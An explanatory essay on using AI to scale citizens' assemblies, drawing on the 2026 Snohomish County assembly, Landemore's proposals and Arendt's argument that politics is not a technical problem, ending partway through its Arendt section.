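# Scaling citizens' assemblies with AI, and the objection that democracy is not an engineering problem

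## How a citizens' assembly works and why it stays small

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, picked by lottery, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it over several days and recommend what a government or other authority should do. Most have a few dozen to a few hundred members. The broader term mini-public covers any small body of this kind, including citizens' juries and Deliberative Polls, which survey a sample of people before and after they discuss a subject. Sortition is selection by lottery, usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population. Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear others' reasons and may change their minds. Elections and opinion polls use aggregation, which combines the views people already hold without asking them to talk.

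Governments have used such bodies on questions from urban planning to abortion. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook from a non-profit institute that promotes assemblies, cites a count by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development of 733 processes between 1986 and October 2023. Political theorists, civic organisations and AI laboratories now propose to involve far more people, or run far more assemblies, using large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can write, summarise, translate and converse. Critics, several of whom draw on the political thinker Hannah Arendt, reply that politics is not a problem with a technical solution, and that a tool for producing agreement faster may remove what made the assembly political. Both positions depend on what assembly members do and which parts of an assembly are hard to scale up.

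### Snohomish County, 2026

Snohomish County, north of Seattle in Washington State, has more than 870,000 residents. *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the think tank New America's notice for a public discussion of the case, describes the county as the largest US jurisdiction to have held a civic assembly, the usual American name for a citizens' assembly. The members' task was to advise the county council on how county government should use AI, but the assembly did not use AI itself. Human facilitators guided the conversations, and the members wrote the proposals. The dispute over scaling concerns assemblies that use AI, whatever their topic, so Snohomish is useful here as an example of the work people do without it.

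An assembly needs an authority willing to receive its advice. The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly, according to *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, The Herald. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, organised the assembly with money from five foundations.

Civic Genius then posted 15,000 invitations to random addresses and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people with no permanent address. The number posted is within the range of 5,000 to 30,000 given by American Public Trust, a US organisation that promotes the model. A program called Panel drew a representative sample of 40 from the people who volunteered, according to National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The organisers balanced the group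 by age, gender, race and ethnicity, and part of the county. They offered each member $500 and provided childcare. A second draw of this kind can correct for young or rural people replying less often, but not for a trait nobody recorded, such as a willingness to give up three weekends.

Accounts of the assembly give different figures for its size because participation fell at each stage. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that Civic Genius recruited 40 people, 32 came on the first day, and 29 took part in the final recommendations. At about 40 hours each, those 29 people contributed about 1,160 hours, which fits New America's figure of more than 1,000 hours of collective work.

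Members spent most of the first weekend in May learning. Academics, a law professor, people from technology companies and a former prime minister of Norway spoke and took questions at various points in the assembly. Members also went through a list of the AI tools the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and a program that suggests questions to emergency call operators. Some were startled, and KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), the fullest account of the meetings, quotes one who asked why they were there if the county had already gone ahead. No county employee addressed them because the county executive's office wanted to protect the independence of the process, but several members would have liked to question the staff they were writing rules for.

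Most of the discussion took place in small groups. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that eight facilitators worked with the members. Civic Genius planned for five tables of eight and kept moving people between them. Members also worked in pairs, where each wrote down a thought and tried it on a partner before sharing it with a table. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, including one in which an obtuse machine answered a call about a heart attack.

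Facilitators also kept participants to the remit, the specific question the council wanted answered, and some participants objected. Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist, complained that facilitators steered people away from the environmental costs of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own list of environmental proposals outside the sessions, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to attach it to the final report as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, defended limiting discussion to what the county controls. Whoever keeps a group to its subject also decides, many times a day, what that subject includes, and an AI facilitator would have the same power.

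Members began drafting by posting ideas on the classroom walls, where others attached notes. One group wanted the county to drop any system whose error rate passed 15 per cent in an audit, while others thought the limit should be closer to 5 per cent. Many of the proposals overlapped, which Youngblood took as a sign that they would have broad appeal, since different people had arrived at them separately. But the members had all heard the same speakers, which could also explain the overlap.

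On the last weekend, 6 and 7 June, members edited the texts on monitors at their tables and then voted anonymously by phone, with a live count on a big screen. A proposal needed 80 per cent to pass. Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed, including a human oversight board and a duty to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system. KNKX reports that several dozen others won more than half the votes but less than 80 per cent, and went into the report as having "broad support". One failed proposal was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or class of jobs. It got 79 per cent. If all 29 members voted, that is 23 votes, one short of the 24 required.

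In the last stage, the authority decides what to do with the proposals. Members were due to present their report on 8 July, and five days later *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council had recognized it. Recognition does not make any of the 35 proposals law. The Herald had reported in January that public hearings would follow, and then a statement of which proposals the council would adopt, which it would not, and why. Jared Mead, one of the two councilmembers behind the project, said the council probably could not adopt them all, but that filing them away would be disappointing.

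### The arithmetic of size

Forty seats for Snohomish County's 870,000 residents is one for about every 22,000 people. An assembly this small is not unusual. The City of Boulder, Colorado, seated 43 people in its first assembly in 2025, for seven full-day meetings. Assemblies stay small partly because they take money and time. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* allows at least two months to secure the authority's commitment and design the process, up to two more months for the lottery, and at least four full days of deliberation. Budgets range from $47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France, and much of the money pays members and skilled facilitators.

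Even with more money, an organiser would be limited by time. Only one person speaks at a time in a plenary session, so if *n* people share *T* hours equally, each gets *T/n* hours. In ten hours, 100 people would get six minutes each, but 10,000 people would get only 3.6 seconds each. Giving all 10,000 six minutes would require them to sit together for 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks.

Small groups avoid this. In a group of *g* people, each member has *T/g* hours to speak, however many other groups are meeting. But every group needs a facilitator, so the total facilitation time is *nT/g* hours, which grows in proportion to the number of people. If 100,000 people spend 25 hours each in groups of ten, each can speak for up to two and a half hours, and the organisers must find 250,000 hours of facilitation, roughly what 140 people do in a year of full-time work. Snohomish had eight facilitators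 for the 32 people who came, a ratio that would require 625,000 hours. Paying members at the Snohomish rate of $12.50 an hour would add about $31 million, and using AI facilitators would not reduce that cost.

Then someone has to combine the results of 10,000 groups. In Snohomish the ideas fitted on the walls of one classroom, and voting on them still took several hours. If each group sent just five proposals, there would be 50,000. A person or a program would have to decide which proposals are effectively the same, which to drop and how to word the rest, and would have more influence over the outcome than any assembly member.

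Members' time to listen is even scarcer. The Snohomish organisers reshuffled the tables, so a member could hear most of the others at close range over three weekends. In the 100,000-person assembly, a member who moved every hour to a table of nine strangers would hear 225 people in 25 hours, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. Adding facilitators, whether human or software, would not raise this number. Beyond a certain size, most members can learn what most others think only from somebody's summary.

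### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin, who devised the Deliberative Poll, described the general form of this difficulty as a trilemma. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain it as a tension between three democratic goals: political equality, meaning that everyone's voice or vote counts the same; mass participation, which they call inclusion; and deliberation, meaning that citizens consider the issue thoughtfully. Familiar institutions achieve two of these goals but not all three.

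An election gives millions of people one equal vote each, but does not require them to discuss anything. An open online forum can let many people take part in a discussion, but not equally, because access is uneven and organised interests can join in large numbers. A mini-public combines equality with deliberation, because a lottery spreads the chance of a seat and facilitators spread the speaking time, but nearly everyone is left out.

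The trilemma describes a strong tendency rather than a strict rule. Tessler and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and study an AI mediator built there, write that the goals "often trade off", so technology might ease the conflict between them. How much it can do so depends partly on what counts as deliberation. In *Five Dimensions of Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2025), Sammy McKinney and Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext say that deliberation requires people to give reasons and listen to one another, largely in real time. By that definition, people who use Polis, a platform for posting short statements and voting on other people's, are not deliberating, though the platform does map their opinions. The trilemma is much easier to escape if written statements and votes count as deliberation.

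### Five meanings of scale

Headcount is also only one of the things that "scale" can mean. McKinney and Chwalisz distinguish five.

| Direction | What increases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out | People taking part in one process | Recent Deliberative Polls with thousands of participants |
| Up | The level of government | A transnational assembly on climate or AI, working across languages |
| Across | The number of processes | The Basque Country in Spain, which went from no assemblies to several local and provincial ones in five years |
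| Deep | The effect on decisions and public debate | A permanent climate assembly, which Basque energy and climate legislation suggests creating |
| In | The quality of the discussion | Better facilitation, clearer briefing material, a check for missing points of view |

The complaints from Snohomish mostly concern the last two rows. Members objected to the narrow remit and the absence of county staff, and some doubted that the council would take them seriously. Expanding the assembly to 40,000 members would not reduce any of these problems. Growth across, which means running more assemblies, would put more decisions before a lottery-selected group but would not make participation a common experience. If the county held a new 40-seat assembly every month, it would need about 1,800 years to seat everyone who lives there now.

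McKinney and Chwalisz do not oppose using AI to scale out, but they worry that it could strip deliberation of its substance, because trust grows slowly and much of it grows between sessions, over coffee or on the walk between venues. They also find it hard to see what AI offers for scaling deep, which in their experience depends on many conversations with officials, usually across party lines. Their position is awkward for both camps because it accepts a good deal of AI in assemblies but denies that the shortage of political influence is a technical problem.

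The tasks that people have offered to AI map onto the stages of an assembly. There are seven, here roughly in order of how much of the members' own work the software takes over:

- Selection: drawing a representative group from the volunteers. Software already does this, and lottery algorithms differ in how evenly they share out the chance of a seat.
- Preparation: drafting invitations, procurement papers and briefing material, or helping members to learn the subject.
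- Translation: letting people who share no language talk to each other.
- Facilitation: an AI facilitator manages turns, prompts quiet members and keeps a group to its subject.
- Summary: condensing what many people or many groups have said, which includes deciding which proposals are the same.
- Mediation: an AI mediator reads the participants' views and drafts a statement that the group might endorse.
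- Delegation: an AI delegate speaks or votes in a person's place by predicting that person's views, so the person need not attend.

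## The case for using AI to reach mass deliberation

An organiser could use software for any of these seven tasks and still seat only forty people. The case for involving millions also needs the premise that something is wrong when a small group deliberates and everyone else does not. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues for that premise in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, written in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared.

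### Legitimacy and the people left out

Landemore starts from deliberative democracy, the theory that laws have the moral authority to command obedience only if they result from a public exchange of reasons that includes everyone as free and equal. A vote alone is not enough, because a majority can win without giving the minority any reason. Yet deliberation breaks down somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. Large societies therefore leave it to representatives, and everyone else has to obey laws they had no part in discussing. This is the conflict between deliberation and participation in Fishkin's trilemma, except that Landemore treats both as conditions of legitimacy, so giving up either is a moral loss.

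Two of the theory's founders disagreed about where deliberation belongs. In 1989, Joshua Cohen described a society whose members justify its terms to one another through public argument, and he did not mention representatives. Jürgen Habermas thought this impractical and undesirable, because democratic procedure depends on a surrounding society that it does not regulate. He divided public life into two tracks. In the first, people in parliaments, courts and agencies test proposals by argument and then decide. In the second, people form opinions without rules in newspapers, cafés and associations, and parties and the media pass these on to the first track as its agenda.

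Landemore doubts that unregulated talk can set a fair agenda. Habermas conceded that it is more exposed to unequal power than parliamentary debate is, and some people never get a hearing. She reads the Brexit vote, the Trump vote and France's Yellow Vest protests as outbursts from people who were no longer heard in the formal system, though many Brexit voters would say that the system worked. She proposes a third track between unregulated public talk and the formal system, in which far more people than a parliament could hold would deliberate in an organised way and set the agenda, while others would still take the decisions. This falls short of Cohen's ideal, but it answers part of Habermas's worry, since most of social life would stay unregulated.

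### France's Great National Debate

France tried something like this in 2019. President Emmanuel Macron answered the Yellow Vests, whose protests had begun over a fuel tax, with a two-month Great National Debate on taxation, public services, the ecological transition and democracy. About 10,000 town-hall meetings took place, each with 10 to 300 people. Residents of more than 16,000 municipalities filled 18,847 grievance books, and a government website received 1.9 million contributions. Organisers also convened 21 assemblies, most of them regional, with members chosen by lot.

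Landemore conservatively estimates that 1.5 per cent of the population, or about a million people, took part. Few of them did work like that of a citizens' assembly. The regional assemblies had about 1,400 members, roughly one in 700 participants. Most of the other activity was posting on a website where people could not reply to each other. The town-hall meetings did allow discussion, but they had no facilitators and their chairs were usually self-appointed, and Landemore saw the familiar hierarchies of age, gender and race take over. Retired people, men and Macron's sympathisers turned up in disproportionate numbers. The working-class people from the edges of towns who had started the Yellow Vest movement mostly stayed away.

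Nobody had worked out how to combine the results, either. Five companies used text analysis and visualisation to find the main areas of agreement, but had no principled way to weigh a grievance book against a website comment or the conclusions of an assembly. Organisers tried to connect the parts only once, in an hour-long slide presentation of provisional results to the regional assemblies on their first night.

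AI could now fill some of these gaps by supplying a facilitator for each of the 10,000 meetings and letting people on the website talk to each other. It could not have got the Yellow Vests to take part. How much each kind of contribution should count is also a political decision, which has to be made before any software can apply it.

### Everyone in one online room

The first of Landemore's two designs comes from Cyril Velikanov, a retired Russian engineer, who calls it Mass Online Deliberation. Thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, enter a single virtual space where they propose ideas, exchange arguments, evaluate the proposals and decide. Each participant addresses the whole community. Since nobody could read everything, an algorithm groups similar proposals and shows everyone an overview. It also selects participants at random to moderate and to rate proposals, and finds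 volunteers to translate. The result is a set of grouped proposals with ratings from those randomly selected participants.

Landemore would let AI do the moderating, organising, editing and translating, and leave people to judge how good each proposal is and how far they agree with it. This would save them time but remove much of what they do with one another. Earlier in the paper, she refuses to consider using AI merely to aggregate written opinions, because even a very detailed picture of what people think lacks the exchange of reasons that makes laws legitimate. A platform where people mostly write, scroll and rate comes close to what she rejects.

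She recognizes that people in so large a crowd have little incentive to make an effort, and that those with unpopular views may go along with the emerging consensus. Participants would also select themselves, as in most of the French debate. When she wrote, only the rating stage had been tried, in a Finnish consultation on off-road traffic law. She therefore puts more weight on a design that still selects participants by lottery.

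### Many assemblies with changing members

The other design is based on the French regional assemblies, but with many more of them. Landemore imagines dividing all 67 million French people into 670,000 assemblies of 100. Members talk in small groups, changing groups until each has spoken with everyone in their assembly. The organisers then reshuffle the assemblies at random and repeat the process until everyone in France has talked to everyone else.

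Landemore calls this too time-consuming. An assembly of 100 introduces each member to at most 99 new people, so meeting everyone else would take about 677,000 rounds. At a day and a half per round, the length of the French regional assemblies, the process would take about 2,800 years. She proposes stopping far earlier, once further conversations add little.

During a discussion, AI would manage turns, translate, check facts and show the group's views, including those of dissenting minorities. Afterwards it would group the arguments. Between rounds it would measure how much conversations overlapped, so that organisers knew when people were repeating the same points, and it would pass promising ideas from one assembly to others. Landemore warns that AI might also spread hostility to minorities this way, and suggests that an ethics committee check the ideas it picks up.

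She has no formula for combining the conclusions of thousands of assemblies, and relies mainly on their converging. Her evidence is that 12 of 18 French assemblies asked for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition, which apparently persuaded Macron to call the Citizens' Convention for Climate. But all of them had been discussing the same themes and had learned from the slide presentation what others were saying, so they did not reach agreement independently. AI that carried ideas between assemblies would deliberately create the same problem. It might speed up agreement, but the agreement would be weaker evidence of what the public would think if it deliberated.

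### How many people are enough?

Both designs make a concession, and Landemore's is to give up the ideal of everyone deliberating together and accept an approximation, in which perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the population serve in rotating assemblies. She argues that people generally accept a referendum in which half the electorate votes, and that the threshold for deliberation should be lower because it asks more of people than voting does.

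As she points out, the comparison is imperfect, because people who did not vote could have done so, while a lottery turns away people who want to take part. Her answer is that everyone would at least be in the pool. That can be true of a single assembly of 150 too, so it cannot be what makes the larger scheme more legitimate, but the higher chance of being selected can. In a country of 67 million, the chance of a seat among 150 is about one in 450,000. If a tenth of the population served each time, a person would have a 65 per cent chance of serving at least once in ten independent draws, and almost everyone would know somebody who had served. Her argument therefore still holds if legitimacy comes in degrees. But if legitimacy requires that everyone deliberate, as in Cohen's version, neither 10 per cent of the population nor 150 people is enough.

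Landemore also suggests a less arbitrary stopping point, when the assemblies have heard a wide enough range of views. That might happen long before millions of people have taken part, which could weaken the case for involving so many. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister and a frequent co-author of Landemore's, says in remarks on the website of moda, Taiwan's digital ministry, that random samples of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to agree on the same thing, and calls this provable. Landemore is more careful, noting that hardly anyone has run parallel assemblies with members from the same pool. If Tang is right, enlarging an assembly beyond 1,000 members would do little to change its conclusions, and the reason for involving millions would have to be that taking part benefits them and makes them more likely to accept the result.

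Cost and recruitment also remain difficult. Even with AI facilitators in every group, paying 10 per cent of France, or 6.7 million people, at the Snohomish rate for 12 hours would cost about $1 billion a round. If fewer than one in ten people accept an invitation, even inviting the whole country would not recruit 10 per cent of it. Landemore would prefer to make service compulsory or offer strong incentives, but either would require legislation and money, which better software would not provide.

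### What AI makes cheaper

In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, the computational social scientists Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) identify three kinds of work that cost little for each extra participant. An LLM can question people about their own views before they join a debate, group and summarise thousands of contributions, and moderate by checking for abuse and preventing a few people from dominating. The cost of using a model to do a task at a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold each year, while the cost of a human facilitator has not.

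They set limits on this help. AI should preserve people's ability to make up their own minds, encourage respect, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and support citizens' work without replacing it. It should make information easier to access but not try to speed up the thinking, because people need time to understand others and reconsider. They also distinguish software that finds agreement in what people have written from software that writes the agreement for them, which they regard as risky.

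Enríquez and colleagues are persuasive about costs but less so about deliberation. People who answer a chatbot's questions or read a summary do so alone, without responding to one another. Some platforms that Enríquez and colleagues praise, including Polis, even disable direct replies to prevent hostile exchanges. By DemocracyNext's stricter definition, much of what AI makes cheaper is preparation for deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues also say that AI does not make judgements on people's behalf in any of these tasks, but a program that decides which proposals are the same, or which comments are uncivil, is making judgements. They acknowledge that LLM summaries tend to underrepresent minority views, and that their evidence comes from carefully designed settings.

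The case for using AI to help with language is stronger, because without that help people often cannot take part at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that simplifies official texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project's researchers found that 92 to 96 per cent of sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. In one example, "life expectancy at birth" becomes how long babies "were expected to live", and 76.8 years is rounded to 77. The simplified version is easier to read but slightly less exact, so an assembly would need someone to check when the difference matters.

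Every stage of an assembly involves a similar bargain:

- In planning, software can sort thousands of suggestions about what the assembly should discuss. This takes some power from the organisers, but may give it to whichever groups send in the most suggestions.
- In learning, a chatbot can answer members' questions at any hour, and can also invent an answer.
- In discussion, live translation spares speakers from pausing for an interpreter, as they had to at the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis. It works worst in languages with little written material to train on, whose speakers already tend to be at a disadvantage.
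- In drafting, a model can produce a text that combines many proposals, but members may find it hard to tell why their own went missing.

Members or staff can correct many of these errors in an assembly of forty. Landemore argues that AI raises much the same concerns about bias and privacy as human facilitators, translators and fact-checkers do. That comparison is fair for one room, but a single program used in 67,000 rooms could bias them all in the same direction. With 67,000 human facilitators, many of the mistakes would cancel out because the facilitators would make different ones.

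### Numbers as political pressure

The central point of Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, is that cheaper discussion does not oblige a government to listen. Tiago Peixoto, an international civil servant who studies participation, complains that enthusiasts rarely explain why more people should take part, and offers seven reasons: civic skills, less polarisation, inclusion, statistical representation, collective intelligence, legitimacy and responsiveness. He considers responsiveness the most important, because the more people take part, the more politically risky it should be to ignore them.

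Better statistical representation is a weaker reason to enlarge an assembly than it looks. Increasing a random sample from 100 people to 1,000 cuts the margin of error from about ten percentage points to about three, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who accept an invitation and people who ignore it. A larger sample with the same bias gives a more precise estimate that is still biased.

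Peixoto's own example shows that large numbers of supporters are not enough to make a government respond. Universal background checks for gun buyers have broad support in the United States, yet legislation has stalled. He concludes that people who have deliberated must also organise, and that AI could make organising easier. One imagined tool would follow legislative calendars and tell supporters that 5,000 more calls by Wednesday would raise an amendment's chance of passing from 32 to 47 per cent. Another would record what each volunteer had done, so that people could see they were not acting alone. A third would look for unlikely allies, such as food-justice campaigners and environmentalists who both want to change farm subsidies.

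Peixoto acknowledges that nobody has built these tools at scale, and that better-funded opponents would probably use them first. He also worries that people who only follow an algorithm's prompts will never learn to organise. His proposal creates another problem for citizens' assemblies. Politicians and the public listen to an assembly partly because its members have no campaign to win, so if it feeds into a lobbying operation, its opponents have a reason to treat it as one more interest group. Still, he has identified a gap in both of Landemore's designs, which end in an agenda that nobody is obliged to act on.

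### "Masses cannot deliberate"

Some supporters of sortition think the whole effort is mistaken. *AI-enabled deliberative democracy*, a 2022 post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, argues against Landemore's paper that meaningful deliberation is possible among a few hundred people at most. The writer sees participation and deliberation as tools for getting good outcomes, not as goals in themselves, and so considers a well-chosen small assembly sufficient. The post also mocks the list of jobs for AI, in which a black box would choose speakers, decide which claims were true, pick the promising ideas and end the discussion when nothing new was being said. If AI is to do all that, the writer suggests, it might as well tell people what to do.

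Landemore accepts much of this. She agrees that millions cannot deliberate together, which is why she proposes many small discussions. The remaining disagreement is over whether a good outcome is enough. People disagree about which outcomes are good, and a citizen who dislikes an assembly's conclusion can reasonably ask why 150 strangers should settle the matter. Supporters of small assemblies need an answer for that citizen, and saying that the assembly reached the right result will convince only those who already agree with it.

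Ireland suggests an answer that does not require mass deliberation, in which a small group deliberates and everyone can vote on its proposal. A citizens' assembly of 99 people recommended changing the abortion law, and two-thirds of voters then approved the change in the 2018 referendum, close to the proportion in the assembly. This is a better alternative to Landemore's plan than a small assembly alone, and it needs far less technology than her plan does. But voters must judge the proposal without the learning and discussion that produced it, and a referendum can handle only a few questions. Larger deliberation could help voters prepare or help choose the questions, which is closer to Landemore's third track than to the ideal she gives up.

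The complaint about the black box is harder to answer. Members can vote to overrule a facilitator who ends a discussion too early, but only if they notice. If a program never passes an idea on to the other assemblies, their members will not know there was a decision to overrule.

### A global assembly on AI

Landemore has since applied these ideas to AI itself. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), which she wrote with Andrew Sorota and Tang, calls for randomly chosen citizens to help govern the technology. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) described several similar plans, including one in which partner organisations hold local dialogues to a common format and a global report combines the findings. This model can operate with little AI because the partners facilitate the dialogues. Connected by Data is now interim secretariat for the Citizens'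 Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance.

In August 2026, Landemore proposed a faster, three-tier process in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do. Models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution within months. People would then discuss and revise the draft online, in real time, with AI facilitators. Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, compares this tier to Engaged California, a state-run platform. Local and national assemblies would follow, and a global citizens' assembly could then approve, change or replace the text.

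The opening tier is close to what Landemore ruled out in 2022. She allowed then that a picture of people's opinions might be a starting point for deliberation, and the new plan uses it that way. But if time runs out, there will be nothing beyond the draft. She accepts that the draft's legitimacy would be limited because chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity. She also accepts that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the people in international surveys. Her defence is that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That shows a document with an unfair origin can improve, but it took those excluded a very long time, and the plan's whole justification is that there may be little time.

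Her September proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), rests on a different argument. It responds to calls for a slower pace from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and compares the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but each will cooperate only if confident that the others will. Suppose that joint restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing is worth 2 whatever the other does, and restraint while the other races is worth nothing. Restraint is then the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. Each side therefore needs assurance about the other, which Landemore and Tang say requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators brought in by the companies could inspect the models but would not reassure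 a rival government. A citizens' assembly might do so if it represented humanity's diversity and was independent of companies and governments.

This depends on the race being a stag hunt. If one government would rather lead alone than have every government hold back, a trusted witness will not change its choice. The members would also need technical evidence they could not check themselves, so the evaluators would still have to be credible.

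The argument calls for an assembly that rivals can trust. Such an assembly might have a few hundred members and human facilitators, so the argument does not depend on AI tools or large numbers of participants. Translation software would be useful to a body drawn from the whole world. But if a frontier company's model translated the testimony or summarised the debate, members would receive the evidence through a party to the race. The August plan has a more serious version of this problem, since it asks the companies to run the consultation on their own platforms. In October, Landemore discussed the plan again with the host, Kevin Frazier, on the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (2026), and they ended by talking about representation, expertise and the power of the platforms.

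## Arendt's argument that politics is not a technical problem

Peixoto wants more people to take part because politicians would find them harder to ignore, and the sortition blogger who attacked Landemore wants small assemblies because they produce good outcomes. If deliberation is only a means, a tool that gets the same result with less talk is an improvement. Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) made the best-known case against treating politics as a means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hannah Arendt*, she fled Germany in 1933, worked for Jewish refugee organisations in Paris and moved to New York in 1941. Her first major book there was about Nazism and Stalinism, and in her later work she kept returning to what those regimes had tried to abolish.

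### Labour, work and action

Arendt (1958), in *The Human Condition*, divided active life into labour, work and action. Labour keeps people alive and never ends, because people who have eaten get hungry again. Work makes lasting things, such as tables and houses, and ends when the thing is finished. Action takes place directly between people, as when somebody calls a meeting, refuses an order or proposes a treaty. One person might do all three in a day by cooking lunch, mending a roof and speaking at a public meeting.

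Arendt linked action to plurality, the fact that "men, not Man, live on the earth and inhabit the world". People are alike enough to understand one another, yet each differs from everyone who has ever lived or will live. They need speech because they differ; people with identical wants could manage with a few signs. On this view, better communication will not remove differences of opinion, because they are part of the reason people have anything to say to each other.

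Action also depends on natality, Arendt's word for the human capacity to begin something new. She traced it to birth, since every newborn is a new person. By acting and speaking, people show who they are, which Arendt distinguished from what they are. A councillor's age, trade and talents are part of what she is, and other people share them. How she behaves when she loses a vote reveals something of who she is, and her colleagues may see it more clearly than she does.

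### Why action has no blueprint

A carpenter begins with a model of the table, shapes the wood to fit it and can check the result against the model. But anyone who acts among other people starts a process that those people, who have plans of their own, will continue, divert or stop, so nobody can know the result beforehand. Arendt thought it impossible in principle to handle human affairs the way we handle things, because we can never define who people are.

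This uncertainty is uncomfortable, and Arendt thought philosophers since Plato had tried to escape it by treating politics as a kind of making. The political theorist Margaret Canovan, in her introduction to the 1998 edition, describes how Plato turned away from Athenian democracy and designed an ideal city. Marx, as Arendt read him, inherited the mistake when he wrote of people making history. To illustrate the danger of treating people as material with no say in what is made of them, Canovan cites Mussolini's admiring remark that Lenin was an artist who had worked in men as others work in marble. Arendt looked for remedies within action itself, in people's ability to forgive each other for what they cannot undo and to make promises that limit the uncertainty of the future.

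Arendt's argument that treating politics as a kind of making leads to coercion is convincing for Lenin but less so for ordinary reform. A council that draws up a bus timetable follows a plan without coercing anyone. Her argument still supports a weaker claim, that a plan covers what the council does but not how residents will respond. They may ride the buses, ignore them, or campaign to bring back the old route, and the council has no right to treat the campaign as a fault in the timetable.

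Arendt offered no alternative to the designs she criticised, apart from some admiring pages on citizens' councils. Canovan says that Arendt "emphatically denied" that it was her job to propose a blueprint or tell anyone what to do. Her work therefore gives reasons to distrust certain ways of thinking about politics, but little guidance on how to run a meeting.

### What statistics leave out

Arendt had a related complaint about the social sciences, that statistical laws hold only for large numbers or long periods, and an unusual act appears in them only as a deviation. The arithmetic supports her on this point. If one person in a group of 100 does something unheard-of, the share of people behaving normally falls by one percentage point. In a group of 10,000 it falls by a hundredth of a point, which no survey would detect. Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat to a white man was the most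 important thing that happened on a bus in December 1955, but a study of bus passengers in Montgomery, Alabama, that month could have left her out without any loss of accuracy.

Arendt thought that a few such events reveal the meaning of a period, and that looking for it in averages discards the subject matter. But people who act politically often rely on averages. Nobody can tell from a single eviction or refused mortgage that a city's housing is segregated, and campaigners used figures to show that it was. Her point is better taken as a warning against mistaking regular behaviour for the whole of public life than as a reason to do without figures.

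She also made a claim about size, which is harder to defend. The more people there are, she wrote, the more likely they are to "behave" and the less likely to tolerate anyone who does not. She said the Greeks knew that a city built on speech and action could survive only with a limited number of citizens, and that large crowds drift towards despotism, by one ruler or by a majority. She seems to confuse the steadiness of averages with the conformity of individuals. An average becomes steadier as a group grows, even if every member remains as eccentric as before. Whether large populations make individuals more conformist is a factual question, and she gives little evidence on it beyond the contrast between the Greek cities and Persia. Big cities, where eccentrics can find each other, suggest that the opposite can happen.

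Elsewhere in the book, Arendt says the main trouble with mass society is the loss of a shared world, not the number of people. This world of things and concerns lies between people like a table, connecting them and keeping them apart. She compares its loss to a séance at which the table vanishes, leaving people facing each other with nothing in common to discuss. A large public could avoid this if it kept a common subject that its members could look at from different sides.

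### Opinion, truth and other people's positions

In her essay "Truth and Politics", included in a 1968 collection, Arendt described how people form political opinions. Dunn (2019), in *Plurality and the Potential for Agreement*, quotes the central passage. Arendt wrote that political thought "is representative", meaning that a person considers an issue from the standpoints of people who are absent and imagines how she would think and feel in their place. The more standpoints she can keep in mind, the more valid her opinion will be.

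Suppose a district is deciding whether to close a village school. In a poll, 60 per cent of residents favour closure. A consultant calculates that it would save $300,000 a year and add 25 minutes to each child's journey. Someone forming an opinion in Arendt's sense would use both findings and also imagine being the nine-year-old on the bus, the parent without a car and the patient whose clinic needs the money. She would think as herself in each of their positions, rather than simply adopt what they say, as a pollster would. She may reach a view that nobody held at the start.

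Arendt based her account of political judgement on Immanuel Kant's account of taste. Kant separated judgements that apply a known rule to a case from judgements for which no rule exists, such as calling something beautiful. Someone who calls a painting beautiful expects others to agree but has no proof that would force them to. Arendt thought that a political speaker, likewise, can give reasons and try to win people over, which she compared to courtship, but cannot compel them to agree. A mathematical proof needs only one competent person and leaves nothing to debate. She therefore thought that treating a political opinion as a proven truth threatened plurality.

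Arendt distinguished facts from opinions. In "Lying in Politics", published in The New York Review of Books in November 1971, she wrote that without a right to unmanipulated factual information "all freedom of opinion becomes a cruel hoax". The consultant's figure for the children's journey is either right or wrong, and anyone who ignores it will judge badly, but it does not settle whether 25 minutes is too long.

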